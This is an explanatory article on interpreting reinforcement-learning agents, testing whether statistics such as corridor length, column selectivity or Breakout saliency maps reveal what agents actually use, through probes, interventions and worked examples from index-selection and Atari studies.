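# Whether a reinforcement-learning agent's decision rule can be read from statistics that correlate with its performance

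## What it means for a trained agent to use a quantity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a maze or a database system, and receives a number, called the reward, that is high when things have gone well. Training finds a way of deciding that earns reward, without anyone specifying how the agent should decide. In modern systems, this decision rule is stored in the connections of a neural network, so people cannot simply read it.

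Researchers therefore often look for clues in quantities that experts already find meaningful, such as the distance to the exit of a maze, the material a chess player has left, or the number of different values in a database column. If the agent's choices correlate with such a quantity, and more strongly as the agent improves, the agent may be working out the quantity and acting on it, but the correlation can also arise for several other reasons.

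### Agents, policies and value estimates

Suppose a maze has four junctions, and an agent starts each episode at one of them, chosen at random. The agent observes the junction's number and a sign giving the lengths of the left and right corridors. It turns left or right and walks to the end of the corridor, which ends the episode. The reward is minus the number of steps. At junctions 1 to 4, the left corridors are 2, 3, 1 and 6 steps long, and the right corridors are 6, 5, 7 and 2 steps long. An agent that turns at random walks 4 steps on average, while the best possible agent averages 2.

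The mapping from what the agent observes to what it does is its policy. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as a policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward it collects over time. Many agents also learn value estimates, which are predictions of that return. V(s) is the return to expect from state s, and Q(s, a) the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every action:

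Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much later reward counts. In the maze nothing follows the corridor, so the term with γ is 0. With α at one half and all estimates starting at 0, the estimate for turning left at junction 1 is −1 after the first walk, −1.5 after the second and −1.75 after the third, and it approaches −2 with further walks.

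A training run consists of thousands or millions of such corrections, and a checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved during the run. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network replaces the table. The network's internal activity is the set of numbers its units compute for a given input. Some algorithms train a policy and a value estimate together but need only the policy after training, so a trained agent may contain a value estimate that does not guide its choices.

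### Four claims about one agent

Suppose a researcher watches a trained agent in the maze and reports that it "uses corridor length". The report could mean any of four things:

1. The agent's choices correlate with corridor length: it takes the shorter corridor more often than chance would have it.
2. Corridor length is decodable: a researcher can predict it from the agent's internal activity.
3. The agent has stored, during training, values that reflect corridor length.
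4. The agent computes which corridor is shorter when it decides, and acts on the result.

Each claim can hold without the one below it. Suppose an agent's network has come to output "left" whatever it receives. The left corridor is shorter at three of the four junctions, so the agent takes the shorter corridor 75% of the time, up from 50% when it turned at random, and its average walk has fallen from 4 steps to 3. Its choices correlate with corridor length, but its internal activity is identical at all four junctions, so nobody could recover a length from it.

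We can add two units to the same network that copy the numbers on the sign, and set their connections to the output to zero. Researchers study what a finished agent's activity contains by using a probe, a simple model that they train on that activity to predict some quantity. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that a probe is the researcher's tool and has no effect on the agent's behaviour. Here the probe predicts both lengths without error, even though the agent still turns left everywhere and training has stored nothing about length in it.

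A third agent ignores the sign and keeps a Q-learning table keyed by junction number. After training, the table holds the corridor lengths as negative numbers, with −2 and −6 for junction 1, −3 and −5 for junction 2, and so on. The agent picks the larger entry, so it always takes the shorter corridor and walks 2 steps on average. It learned the lengths from the reward on each training walk and doesn't compute them when it decides.

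The last agent reads the sign, subtracts one number from the other and turns towards the smaller. It is indistinguishable from the agent with the table during training, but the two behave differently when the builders swap the left and right corridors at every junction and repaint the signs to match.

| Agent | Shorter corridor taken | Average steps | Lengths decodable | Average steps after the exchange |
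|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 3 of 4 | 3 | No | 5 |
| Always turns left, copies the sign | 3 of 4 | 3 | Yes | 5 |
| Looks up stored values | 4 of 4 | 2 | Yes | 6 |
| Compares the numbers on the sign | 4 of 4 | 2 | Yes | 2 |

The agent with the table now does worse than one that turns at random, because every value it stored leads it to turn the wrong way. A probe trained on its activity before the exchange would still output the old lengths.

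This agent uses length only in the sense that it compares stored numbers that equal the corridor lengths. Overwriting the −2 at junction 1 with −9 makes the agent turn right, so the stored numbers do affect its choice. The actual length of the corridor in front of it does not. This distinction makes no difference to predictions of what the agent does in the old maze, but it is essential for predicting what it does in the rebuilt one.

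Real networks show similar gaps, especially between what a probe can find and what the network acts on. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that decodable information may be "leftover" from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar work on human vision, in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Even a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activity, can find information the network does not use. In the maze, a linear probe reads the lengths perfectly from two units that are connected to nothing. Yet according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers have tended to think that linear probes reveal features the network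 uses, while more complex probes may pick up features it does not.

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured reward and decodability separately in trained agents. The tasks use small automata, machines that move between a few states as symbols arrive. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, chooses the symbol on about half the steps, and earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. Allchin knows the automaton, and therefore the true state at each step and the best achievable success rate. In one task, the sequence had to end in 1000. A probe predicted the state 62 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common state, yet the agent earned only 0.41 of the best achievable reward.

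Agents rarely earned high reward without a decodable state. Allchin trained agents on 153 new automata, and in 106 of them the probe failed to recover the state adequately. Only 2 of those 106 reached 85% of the best achievable reward. So in these tasks a very successful agent usually encoded the state, which makes high reward some evidence of encoding. Low reward was weak evidence either way, because among nine tasks with clearly suboptimal agents, the probe's advantage over guessing ranged from 3 to 65 points.

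### Tracking a statistic through training

Researchers more often start with a reward curve than with a probe. The curve shows whether an agent is improving but very little about how. The two perfect agents in the maze, for example, both end at an average of 2 steps. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) note that in larger tasks, too, a policy may change while the return stays the same, and the alternative strategies may differ greatly in meaning. They extract logical rules from an agent's behaviour and measure, among other things, how well the rules match its actions and how much the rules change during training.

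Researchers usually pick a domain statistic, a number that experts would look at, compute it at each checkpoint, and plot it beside the reward. If the two rise together, they infer that the agent has learned the corresponding rule. In the maze, the statistic might be how often the agent takes the shorter corridor. For the agent that always turns left, it climbs from 50% to 75% while the average walk shrinks from 4 steps to 3, and the plot would make the agent look halfway to learning about length. In *Learning Index Selection with Structured Action Spaces*, Welborn, Schaarschmidt and Yoneki (2019) tracked such a statistic, the selectivity ratio, for an agent that chooses database indexes, and warned against reading too much into it.

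The statistic can also come from inside the network. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained agents on three versions of the video game Pong: the ordinary game, one with a second ball that brought no points, and one in which both balls counted. Their measure of attention traces the network's output back through its layers and gives each pixel a share of the credit. To compare the ball, the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle, they averaged the shares over each object's pixels, leaving out pixels that received none, and tracked these averages through training. In successful agents, attention to the agent's own paddle emerged late, at about the time the score went up.

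Beylier and colleagues also tested the attention measure against the agents' behavior. In 100 trials, they launched both balls so that the balls arrived at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. Agents with more attention on one ball tended to go for that ball, and agents trained with the worthless ball still sometimes went for it, as the attention measure had suggested. This is good support for the measure for the balls, but not for the paddle. The idea that agents began to score because they had begun to track their own paddle is still supported only by timing.

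How much this matters depends on why people want the answer. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, distinguish developers who want to know why an agent fails, users who want to know whether to trust it, and regulators who want accountability. They propose to test an explanation method by giving it to a programmer, in their plan an AI coding agent, along with a deliberately broken agent, and measuring how well the repaired agent performs. One of their planned faults is a data-centre cooling agent trained on summer weather and used in winter. A correlation between its actions and some temperature statistic in summer would be a reasonable guide to its behaviour the following week, but predicting its behaviour in winter requires knowing what it responds to. This matters even more for repair. In the rebuilt maze, the agent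 with the table needs new training, the one that copies the sign without acting on it needs a working connection to its output, and the one that compares the numbers needs no repair.

### Changing the environment and changing the activity

To test whether an agent uses a quantity or the quantity merely correlates with its performance, researchers intervene by changing something in the environment or inside the network and seeing what follows.

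*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) gives a clear example of an environmental intervention. An agent has to collect a pill from one of the two ends of a T-shaped maze, whose floor is either grass or sand. One agent trained only in mazes where the floor type indicated the pill's side, and another trained in all four combinations of floor and side. In the first kind of maze, both agents went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left, so an observer could not tell them apart. The experimenters then set the pill's position independently of the floor. When the pill was on the left, the agent with varied training still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536, close to chance.

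Statisticians write the two measurements differently. P(left | pill left) is the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is found on the left. P(left | do(pill left)) is the probability that it goes left when someone puts the pill there. The two probabilities differ when a confounder, a common cause, ties the pill to something else the agent responds to. Here, the design of the training mazes tied the pill to the floor. Moving the pill had shown that the suspected rule was wrong, but finding the right one took a further guess and a further experiment. When the experimenters set the floor type, the first agent's choice followed it with probability 0.996 for grass and 0.987 for sand, while the other agent's probabilities stayed close to one half.

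An internal intervention edits the network's activity without changing the environment. In the maze, a researcher could change the unit that holds the left corridor's length from 2 to 8 at junction 1. The agent that compares the numbers would then turn right, while the agent that copies the sign without acting on it would still turn left. An agent uses a quantity if changing only its representation of that quantity changes what the agent does.

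Allchin ran a version of this test on agents whose automaton accepted sequences ending in 101. Allchin shifted the activity along the direction that the probe associated with the new state and counted how often the agent's preferred action changed to the one required in that state. Across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the edit produced that action in 4 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% for a control edit of the same size in a random direction. Two runs were at the control level and three were above it. Whether an agent used a state that a probe could read therefore depended partly on the training run, so a finding about one trained network may not apply to another trained the same way.

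The two kinds of intervention are not interchangeable. Overwriting a stored value changes the choice of the maze agent with the table, just as overwriting a length changes the choice of the agent that reads the sign, so the internal edit alone would count both as users of length. Exchanging the corridors distinguishes them. Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An edit that changes behaviour shows that a component matters, but several accounts of what the component does may still fit. They advise researchers to state the proposed operation before making an edit, and to derive from it where the effect should appear and which quantities should not change.

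## Database indexing: does the agent prefer selective columns?

A database table has one row per record and one column per attribute, such as a date or an order number. To find the rows with a certain value in some column, the system can check every row or look the value up in an index. An index is a separate structure that keeps the values of one or more columns in order, together with the locations of the matching rows. The *Introduction* to indexes in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, compares an index to the alphabetical one at the back of a book. Indexes take up disk space, and the system must update them whenever the table changes, so it is better to remove an index that queries seldom use.

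Index selection means deciding which indexes to build for an expected set of queries, called a workload. Administrators do this by hand or with advisory software, and researchers have trained reinforcement-learning agents to do it. Human experts look first at how selective a column is, which raises the question of whether a successful agent does too.

### What makes a good index

LINEITEM is a table in TPC-H, a standard benchmark that consists of invented business data. In its smallest standard size, the table has about 6 million rows, one for each item in an order. A column's selectivity is its number of distinct values divided by the number of rows. L_ORDERKEY, which holds the order number, has a column selectivity of 0.24, so each order number occurs in about 4 rows on average. L_SHIPINSTRUCT holds one of four shipping instructions, so its column selectivity is 4 / 6,000,000, or practically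 0.

An index on L_ORDERKEY narrows a search to the 4 or so rows of one order, while an index on L_SHIPINSTRUCT still leaves about 1.5 million rows to fetch. Fetching rows through an index adds overhead, so reading the whole table may be faster in the second case. The query planner, which chooses between these methods, can ignore an index that would not help.

Column order matters because an index on several columns sorts its entries by the first column, then by the second among entries with the same first value, and so on. A phone book sorted by surname and then first name is of little help to someone who knows only the first name. According to PostgreSQL's *Multicolumn Indexes*, equality conditions on the leading columns always narrow the search, as does a range condition on the next column, but conditions on columns further to the right may not. An index on L_ORDERKEY and then L_SHIPINSTRUCT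 therefore also serves queries about L_ORDERKEY alone, while the reverse order generally does not. Recent versions of PostgreSQL can work around this limit by searching once for each value of the leading column, which helps when that column has few values, but the experiments below used an older version that cannot do this.

### Two agents for the same task

The agents of Welborn and colleagues work through a workload one query at a time. For each query, an agent either builds nothing or builds one index on up to three of the columns in the query. The system then runs the query, and the agent receives the reward

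reward = −(w₁ × size of the new index) − (w₂ × time taken by the query)

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. Without the first term, an agent could do well by indexing everything. The indexes accumulate over the workload, so one that the agent builds for an early query may help with a later one. At the end, the system drops them all and the next workload begins.

The agent's input is a list of tokens. For a query that counts the rows where L_PARTKEY = 40559 and L_ORDERKEY = 47914, the list contains the two column names and the two equals signs, followed by any existing indexes that share a column with the query. The list omits the numbers. This design follows *LIFT* (2018), an indexing system for the MongoDB database that reduces each query to its names and operators and marks any column that already has an index.

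Welborn and colleagues compared two designs. Their baseline is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the values Q(s, a). After some shared layers, it splits into three branches, one for each position in the index, and each branch picks one of the query's columns or "none". For example, the output (2, 1, 0) means an index on the second column and then the first. The branches choose separately, so the agent builds no index only if all three pick "none".

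The other design treats index selection as an ordering problem. For a query with three columns, the agent orders the three columns and a stop marker, and the columns before the marker form the index, in that order. The network first processes each column together with its operator and the existing indexes that involve it, then relates the columns to each other. It outputs a table of scores for placing each item in each position. The Sinkhorn operator takes exponentials to make the scores positive, then repeatedly divides each row and then each column of the table by its sum until all rows and columns sum to 1. For two items with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) after the exponentials, the table converges to (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), which favours putting the first item first. The agent then rounds the table to a definite order.

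Rounding alone would make the network hard to train, because a small change in its connections usually leaves the order unchanged. The scaled table changes smoothly, so training can use it. A second network estimates the reward for a given order, and training adjusts the first network to produce orders with higher estimates. The method is called Sinkhorn policy gradient (SPG).

Welborn and colleagues trained three SPG agents and three DQN agents on 100 workloads of 25 queries, or 2,500 decisions per agent. Every query counted the LINEITEM rows that met up to three conditions. They then tested the agents on three more workloads. At the 80th percentile of query time, both kinds of agent beat an automatic search tool by 33%. SPG matched DQN's speed with a set of indexes almost 40% smaller.

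### The selectivity ratio and its chance level

Agents that learn video games need orders of magnitude more experience than this, and Welborn and colleagues were surprised that indexing agents did so well on so little. They wondered whether the agents had picked up the rules of thumb that an administrator would use, starting with the preference for selective columns. To find out, they tracked the selectivity ratio through training:

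selectivity ratio = average selectivity of the indexed columns / average selectivity of the columns in the query

For a query with conditions on L_ORDERKEY and L_SHIPINSTRUCT, the average selectivity of the columns is (0.24 + 0) / 2 = 0.12. If the agent indexes only L_ORDERKEY, the ratio of the indexed columns' average selectivity to the query's average is 0.24 / 0.12 = 2. If it indexes both columns, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.12 = 1.

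| Index built | Selectivity ratio | Also narrows a search on L_ORDERKEY alone |
|---|---|---|
| L_ORDERKEY | About 2 | Yes |
| L_ORDERKEY, then L_SHIPINSTRUCT | 1 | Yes |
| L_SHIPINSTRUCT, then L_ORDERKEY | 1 | No |
| L_SHIPINSTRUCT | About 0 | No |

The two middle rows have the same ratio because an average ignores the order of the columns, although that order determines whether the index can serve other queries. They also show that an agent with no preference can score 1 by copying the query's columns into the index. Choosing at random also gives a ratio of 1 on average. For example, an agent that picks one of the two columns by tossing a coin scores 2 half the time and 0 the other half. The chance level is also 1 for longer queries, because if every column is equally likely to be indexed, the expected selectivity of the indexed columns equals the average for the query.

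The ratio stayed around 1 or slightly above it for both kinds of agent while they performed well. This is weak evidence that the agents prefer selective columns, and even weaker evidence that they follow a rule based on selectivity. It is not strong evidence against either, because the ratio has little room to rise. A query with one column always scores 1 if the agent indexes that column, and a query with three columns can score at most 3. The ratio is also undefined when the agent builds no index, so the curve leaves out the decisions in which an agent judged an index not worth its size.

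Welborn and colleagues also trained for longer than 100 workloads. The ratio rose further, but the reward hardly did. They suggested that the agents' strategies may already have been good enough for such a small task. Another possibility is that selectivity had little to do with the reward, since any two curves that climb during training will correlate. Welborn and colleagues concluded that the ratio may correlate with an agent's ability, but that people should not take it to mean that the agent "tries to infer selectivity information from a raw reward".

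Indexing a selective column can lower an agent's reward. L_ORDERKEY is selective, but LINEITEM comes with a default index that starts with it. A second index on L_ORDERKEY takes up space and often adds nothing, so an agent may get more reward by not indexing the column. An agent that learned this would index a highly selective column less often as it improved.

### What the input rules out

A more direct argument comes from the input to Welborn and colleagues' agents, which consists of column names, operators and existing indexes. It contains no rows, distinct-value counts or other statistics about the data. The network no longer changes after training, so the same input leads to the same choice whatever the table contains. The trained agent therefore does not compute selectivity when it decides. If someone filled L_ORDERKEY with four values and L_SHIPINSTRUCT with millions, the agent would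 still build the same indexes for the same queries.

The agent could still have stored something about selectivity during training. An index on a selective column tends to shorten query times, a shorter time means a higher reward, and the reward changes the network's response to that column's name. Each name is an arbitrary number that the network turns into a list of adjustable values, so anything the network learns to associate with a name must come from rewards. Such an agent resembles the maze agent that looked up a stored value for each junction and failed when the corridors changed places.

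For each column name, an agent can learn roughly how much an index on that column has increased the reward, so the stored value would probably not be selectivity itself. The reward depends on query time and index size, and selectivity is only one influence on those. How common the requested values are, how often the column appears in other queries, which indexes already exist and what the planner does with them also matter. Because selectivity is one cause of the increase in reward, it will often correlate with the stored value in ordinary data.

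An experiment could show whether the agent's preference depends on the data in the columns. Researchers would swap the contents of two columns while keeping their names, adjust the constants in the queries to match, and train new agents. If the new agents preferred the other name, the preference would depend on the data. If they preferred the same name as before, it would have to come from something else, such as how often the name occurs in the workload. Testing the old agents without retraining would show only how much performance they lose, because their input guarantees that they make the same choices for the same queries and indexes.

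A second version would test whether the agent prefers selective columns or useful indexes. Suppose half the rows of a column share one value, the other rows all have different values, and the queries always ask for the shared value. The column's selectivity is about 0.5, higher than that of L_ORDERKEY, but an index on it would be useless because each query has to fetch half the table. An agent that learns which indexes increase its reward should stop indexing this column, so the agent's selectivity ratio should fall as its reward rises.

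### An agent that receives selectivities

The argument from the input does not apply to every indexing agent. In *The Case for Automatic Database Administration using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Schuhknecht and Dittrich (2018) described an agent called NoDBA whose main input is the selectivity of each query on each column of the database. They computed these selectivities by running every query once beforehand. The agent then adds up to three single-column indexes, one at a time, and its reward grows with the factor by which the indexes reduce the cost of the workload.

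NoDBA defines selectivity differently. Each entry in its table is the share of a database table's rows that meet the query's condition on a column, so a smaller number means a more selective condition. Columns that the query does not restrict get a 1. If a column has D distinct values in N rows, its column selectivity is D/N, but an "equals" condition on one of those values matches 1/D of the rows on average. For such conditions, the average entry therefore falls as column selectivity rises within a table. In LINEITEM, L_ORDERKEY has a column selectivity of 0.24 and an average entry of about 0.0000007, while L_SHIPINSTRUCT has a column selectivity of 0.0000007 and an average entry of 0.25. NoDBA's entries also depend on the constants in the query, which Welborn and colleagues' agents never receive.

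NoDBA's network could therefore compare selectivities at the moment of decision, but that does not mean it does so. Sharma and colleagues tested it on three workloads of five queries each, all on LINEITEM:

| Workload | No indexes | Index on every column | NoDBA's three indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,681 ms | 214 ms | 214 ms |
| Second | 2,630 ms | 1,207 ms | 543 ms |
| Third | 3,668 ms | 1,871 ms | 3,377 ms |

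In the first two workloads, three indexes did at least as well as a full set. But the queries in those workloads all used the same small group of columns, so an agent that always indexed the same three columns could have done well without comparing columns. In the third workload, where the queries used all the columns of the table, the agent saved only 8%.

In the third workload, three of the five queries had a very narrow condition on L_ORDERKEY. One asked for order numbers below 10, which only a few dozen of the 6 million rows can meet. With an index on every column, each of these three queries took less than 1.4 ms. With the indexes NoDBA chose, they took between 621 and 1,029 ms, so the agent had almost certainly not indexed L_ORDERKEY, even though its input contained extremely small numbers for that column in three of five rows. This is an inference from the timings for a single workload,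 but it counts against the idea that the agent simply picked the most selective conditions.

Researchers could test this directly by swapping the entries for two columns in the agent's input while leaving the queries and data unchanged. If the agent's choice followed the entries, it would be using them to decide which column to index. Swapping entries is better than setting them to zero, because a zero in NoDBA's table means that no row meets the condition, which would make the column look as selective as possible.

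### Range queries and reused indexes

Welborn and colleagues supported their account of SPG with two further statistics about the decision not to build an index, one concerning range queries and the other index reuse. On the test workloads, SPG built no index for 50% of queries, compared with 9.3% for DQN. The indexes SPG did build averaged 2.14 columns, compared with 1.43 for DQN.

Range queries contain a condition such as "less than" or "greater than". They usually match more rows than queries for a single value, so the planner is less likely to use an index for them, and an agent that has learned when indexes help should skip them more often. Welborn and colleagues reported that SPG built no index for 48% of range queries, compared with 8.7% for DQN, and listed better handling of range queries as an advantage of SPG's design.

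SPG skipped 48% of range queries and 50% of all queries, while DQN skipped 8.7% of range queries and 9.3% of all queries. Neither agent skipped range queries more often than other queries, so SPG's high rate on range queries reflects its high rate overall.

The paper also gives the share of skipped queries that were range queries, 60% for SPG and 40% for DQN. SPG's 60% is slightly less than the share of range queries in its whole workload, so it doesn't suggest that SPG singled them out. Half of SPG's queries were skipped, so the skipped range queries make up 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of all its queries. If these are 48% of the range queries, then range queries make up 0.30 / 0.48, or about 62%, of the total. The last two columns below are calculated this way from the published figures; Welborn and colleagues did not report them.

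| Agent | All queries skipped | Range queries skipped | Other queries skipped (calculated) | Range queries as a share of all (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 50% | 48% | 53% | 62% |
| DQN | 9.3% | 8.7% | 10% | 43% |

The two numbers in the last column should be identical if both agents faced the same queries, and rounding cannot explain the gap. The percentages may come from different workloads or different ways of averaging. With only three test workloads of 25 queries, a difference of two points amounts to a few queries, so the best reading is that neither agent responds to range conditions.

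The second statistic concerns intersections, where a query can use an existing index. Welborn and colleagues counted an opportunity whenever some of the query's columns, in some order, matched the beginning of an existing index. They counted it as taken if the agent built no new index and PostgreSQL then used such an existing one. DQN took few opportunities throughout training, while SPG took more as training went on. Welborn and colleagues found this especially compelling and interpreted it as an ability to take account of existing indexes.

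By this definition, an agent can take an opportunity only by building no index for a query, and SPG skipped queries more than five times as often as DQN. If each agent skipped queries at its usual rate regardless of existing indexes, SPG could take up to 50% of its opportunities and DQN no more than 9.3%, which would produce a large gap. A rising curve for SPG could also mean only that it skipped more queries as training went on.

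The design of the outputs also contributes to the gap. For a query with three columns, an agent that ordered SPG's four items at random would put the stop marker first, and so build nothing, 1 time in 4. An agent that chose at random in each of DQN's three branches would pick "none" in all three 1 time in 64. Untrained networks do not choose uniformly, but the calculation shows how much more easily SPG can build nothing by chance.

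A better comparison would be within each agent. If SPG skipped 80% of the queries that could use an existing index and 20% of the others, it would clearly be treating the two groups differently. The paper contains one small example of this kind. In one test workload, DQN built indexes starting with L_ORDERKEY for five queries, and SPG built nothing for four of them. Three of these four then used the default index. But an agent that skipped each query at random with a 50% chance would skip at least four out of five in 19% of cases. Welborn and colleagues also picked the example as an illustration, and they acknowledged that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from it.

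Better evidence for SPG is that it matched DQN's speed with far fewer indexes, so its skipping cannot have done much harm. The workloads may partly explain this result, because simple queries dominated the average time. Researchers could check by deleting DQN's indexes at random until its set was as small as SPG's, then comparing the query times.

SPG's input also includes the existing indexes and the columns they involve, so the argument that rules out selectivity does not rule out that the agent takes existing indexes into account. Researchers could easily test this by giving a trained SPG agent the same query with and without the existing index in its input. If the agent relies on that index, it should build a new one when the index is left out.

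### Later index advisors and changes in the data

In *Breaking It Down*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared seventeen index advisors, some learned and some built on fixed search rules. In one experiment, they trained the learned advisors on a 1-gigabyte database and tested them on a 10-gigabyte one. The rule-based advisors, which search afresh on each database, performed about as well on the larger database as on the smaller one, but the learned advisors did worse. For SWIRL, a reinforcement-learning advisor, the share of query cost that its indexes saved fell by 14.89% on average on a version of TPC-H with unevenly distributed values. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the learned policies were tailored to their training data.

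This fits the idea that such advisors store what worked during training, but it does not test selectivity. When TPC-H grows tenfold, orders and items grow together, so the selectivity of L_ORDERKEY stays at about 0.24 and that of L_SHIPINSTRUCT stays close to 0. An advisor that had memorised which of the two is more selective would still be right. The changes were in table sizes, index sizes and query costs. Unlike Welborn and colleagues' agents, SWIRL also receives cost estimates from the database, so a trained copy can respond to changes in the data to some extent.

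Zhou and colleagues also tested which inputs mattered by setting each one to zero in turn and measuring the loss in performance. One of their advisors, DRLindex, receives each column's selectivity and a table of which columns the queries use, and it depended most on the table. Selectivity may have mattered less because of how the advisor was trained. If selectivity is a fixed property of each column, it is the same in every workload on one database, and a network can learn little from an input that never varies. The test also has a weakness, because zeroing an input can produce combinations of inputs that were absent from training, and performance may drop for that reason alone.

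Other tests have changed the queries and left the data alone. In *TRAP*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues altered queries slightly to make index advisors fail. They gave the same learned advisors either a coarse input, which recorded only which columns occurred, or a finer one with operators and estimated costs. The advisors lost more of their performance with the coarse input, by 14% when the alterations could introduce new columns from the same tables and by 22% when they could only rearrange existing ones. In *UTune* (2026), which compared advisors on a changing stream of queries, SWIRL's performance held steady after one change that hurt its competitors but was the worst of all after another. These results show how much an advisor depends on familiar queries, but not whether it responds to selectivity.

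Some newer systems choose promising columns before the agent starts. In Wang and Yoneki (2025), in *AutoIndexer*, a first step scores each column by how much an index on it would reduce the estimated cost of the queries that mention it:

benefit of column c = average over those queries of (cost without the index − cost with the index) / cost without the index

The agent then works on a workload that keeps the more promising columns. If its choices had a high selectivity ratio, the first step might be the reason, since even an agent that chose at random among the remaining columns would seem to prefer selective ones. To test for a preference, the ratio would have to compare the agent's choices with the columns it could still choose from.

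Language models complicate the argument from the input because they can guess something about a column's selectivity from its name. In *AMAZe*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an index advisor from several copies of a language model that work on different parts of the task. They point out that a column called country_name very likely has fewer distinct values than one called order_id. Their advisor also receives an estimate of the number of distinct values in each column and a summary of how the values are distributed, so it doesn't have to guess. When they replaced this prepared input with the raw queries and the structure of the database, the average reduction in running time on TPC-H fell from 61.33% to 29.52%. This drop cannot be attributed to the missing estimates of distinct values, because the prepared input also contained operators, index sizes and estimated savings, and was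 much shorter than the raw queries.

Li and colleagues also state that learned advisors need retraining when the underlying data change, but their experiments don't test this. None of the experiments above swapped the contents of two columns while keeping the column names fixed. After such a swap, a language model that receives only names would predictably keep treating order_id as a selective column, even if it now held only four values.

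## Atari games: does the agent aim at the tunnel or read the score?

Welborn and colleagues' indexing agents could not compute selectivity when they chose an index, because their input lacked the information needed. That argument rules out little for an agent that plays a video game from the screen, because every frame contains the ball, the walls, the enemies and the score, and the agent's choices could depend on any of them. To find out which, researchers make saliency maps, pictures of which parts of an input most affect a network's output. According to Saulières, most experiments that used saliency maps to study agents were on games for the Atari 2600, an early home console.

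In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points. Knocking out a whole column opens a tunnel to the space above the wall, where the ball bounces between the ceiling and the top bricks and scores quickly. Strong agents often open tunnels, but that doesn't by itself show that they aim at them.

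### How researchers make a saliency map

The simplest method uses gradients. It calculates, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Gradients take little compute, but they can miss causes whose effects come in jumps. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console so that they could compute gradients through a machine whose workings they knew completely. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's position is a whole number, so the plain gradient from joystick to screen was zero. Relying on it would suggest, wrongly, that the joystick has no effect. The experiment tested the console, not a trained agent.

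Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region at a time instead. For a frame I and a chosen location, the altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

where A is a blurred copy of the frame, and M is a mask that is highest at the location and fades out around it. The saliency of the location is

S = ½ × sum over actions of (score for I − score for I′)²

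where the scores are the numbers that the network converts into the probabilities of the actions. A second map does the same for the value estimate. The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels and the locations were 5 pixels apart, which makes 256 altered frames per map.

Suppose a network gives the actions left, stay and right the scores 2, 0.5 and 0.1. Blurring the ball changes them to 1, 0.5 and 1.1, so the saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1, and the preferred action switches from left to right. Blurring a brick changes them to 3, 0.5 and −0.9. The saliency is again 1, but the preference for left grows stronger. If a third blur lowered all three scores by 1, the saliency would be 1.5 and the choice would not change.

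A third method masks whole objects. A program finds an object by comparing the frame with a template, paints over the object in the background colour, and records the change in the agent's Q-values. Finally, some networks contain an attention mechanism, which weights parts of the picture differently, and researchers display those weights as a map.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods that make saliency maps by altering the input, in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned, and whether removing salient pixels affected the output. They also warn that each Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. A region can therefore be salient because it affects all the Q-values together, as in the last blur above.

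### From a map to a rule

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents for 40 million frames and watched videos of them playing with saliency maps laid over the screen. In one Breakout game, the map for the value estimate showed little at first. Twenty frames later, it highlighted the far left of the wall and stayed on it for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode". They also compared checkpoints ten million frames apart. Saliency was unfocused at first, but later the value map highlighted the upper left corner, which they took as a sign that the agent was learning the value of tunneling.

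Both observations concern the value estimate, whereas the map for the policy shifted towards the ball and the paddle during training. An open tunnel predicts reward well whether the agent aimed for it or the ball just kept returning to the same column. The maps are therefore reasonable evidence that the tunnel affects the predicted reward, but weak evidence about where the agent tries to send the ball.

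Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on a case with a known answer. They added pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained new agents to predict those moves. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. The maps clearly distinguished the two kinds of agent in all three games. When 31 students watched the agents play Breakout, 35.5% judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy, and 58.1% did so after they also saw the maps. So a map can show where an agent gets its information, at least when one small region holds the whole answer, but the tunnelling claim is about what the agent does with that information.

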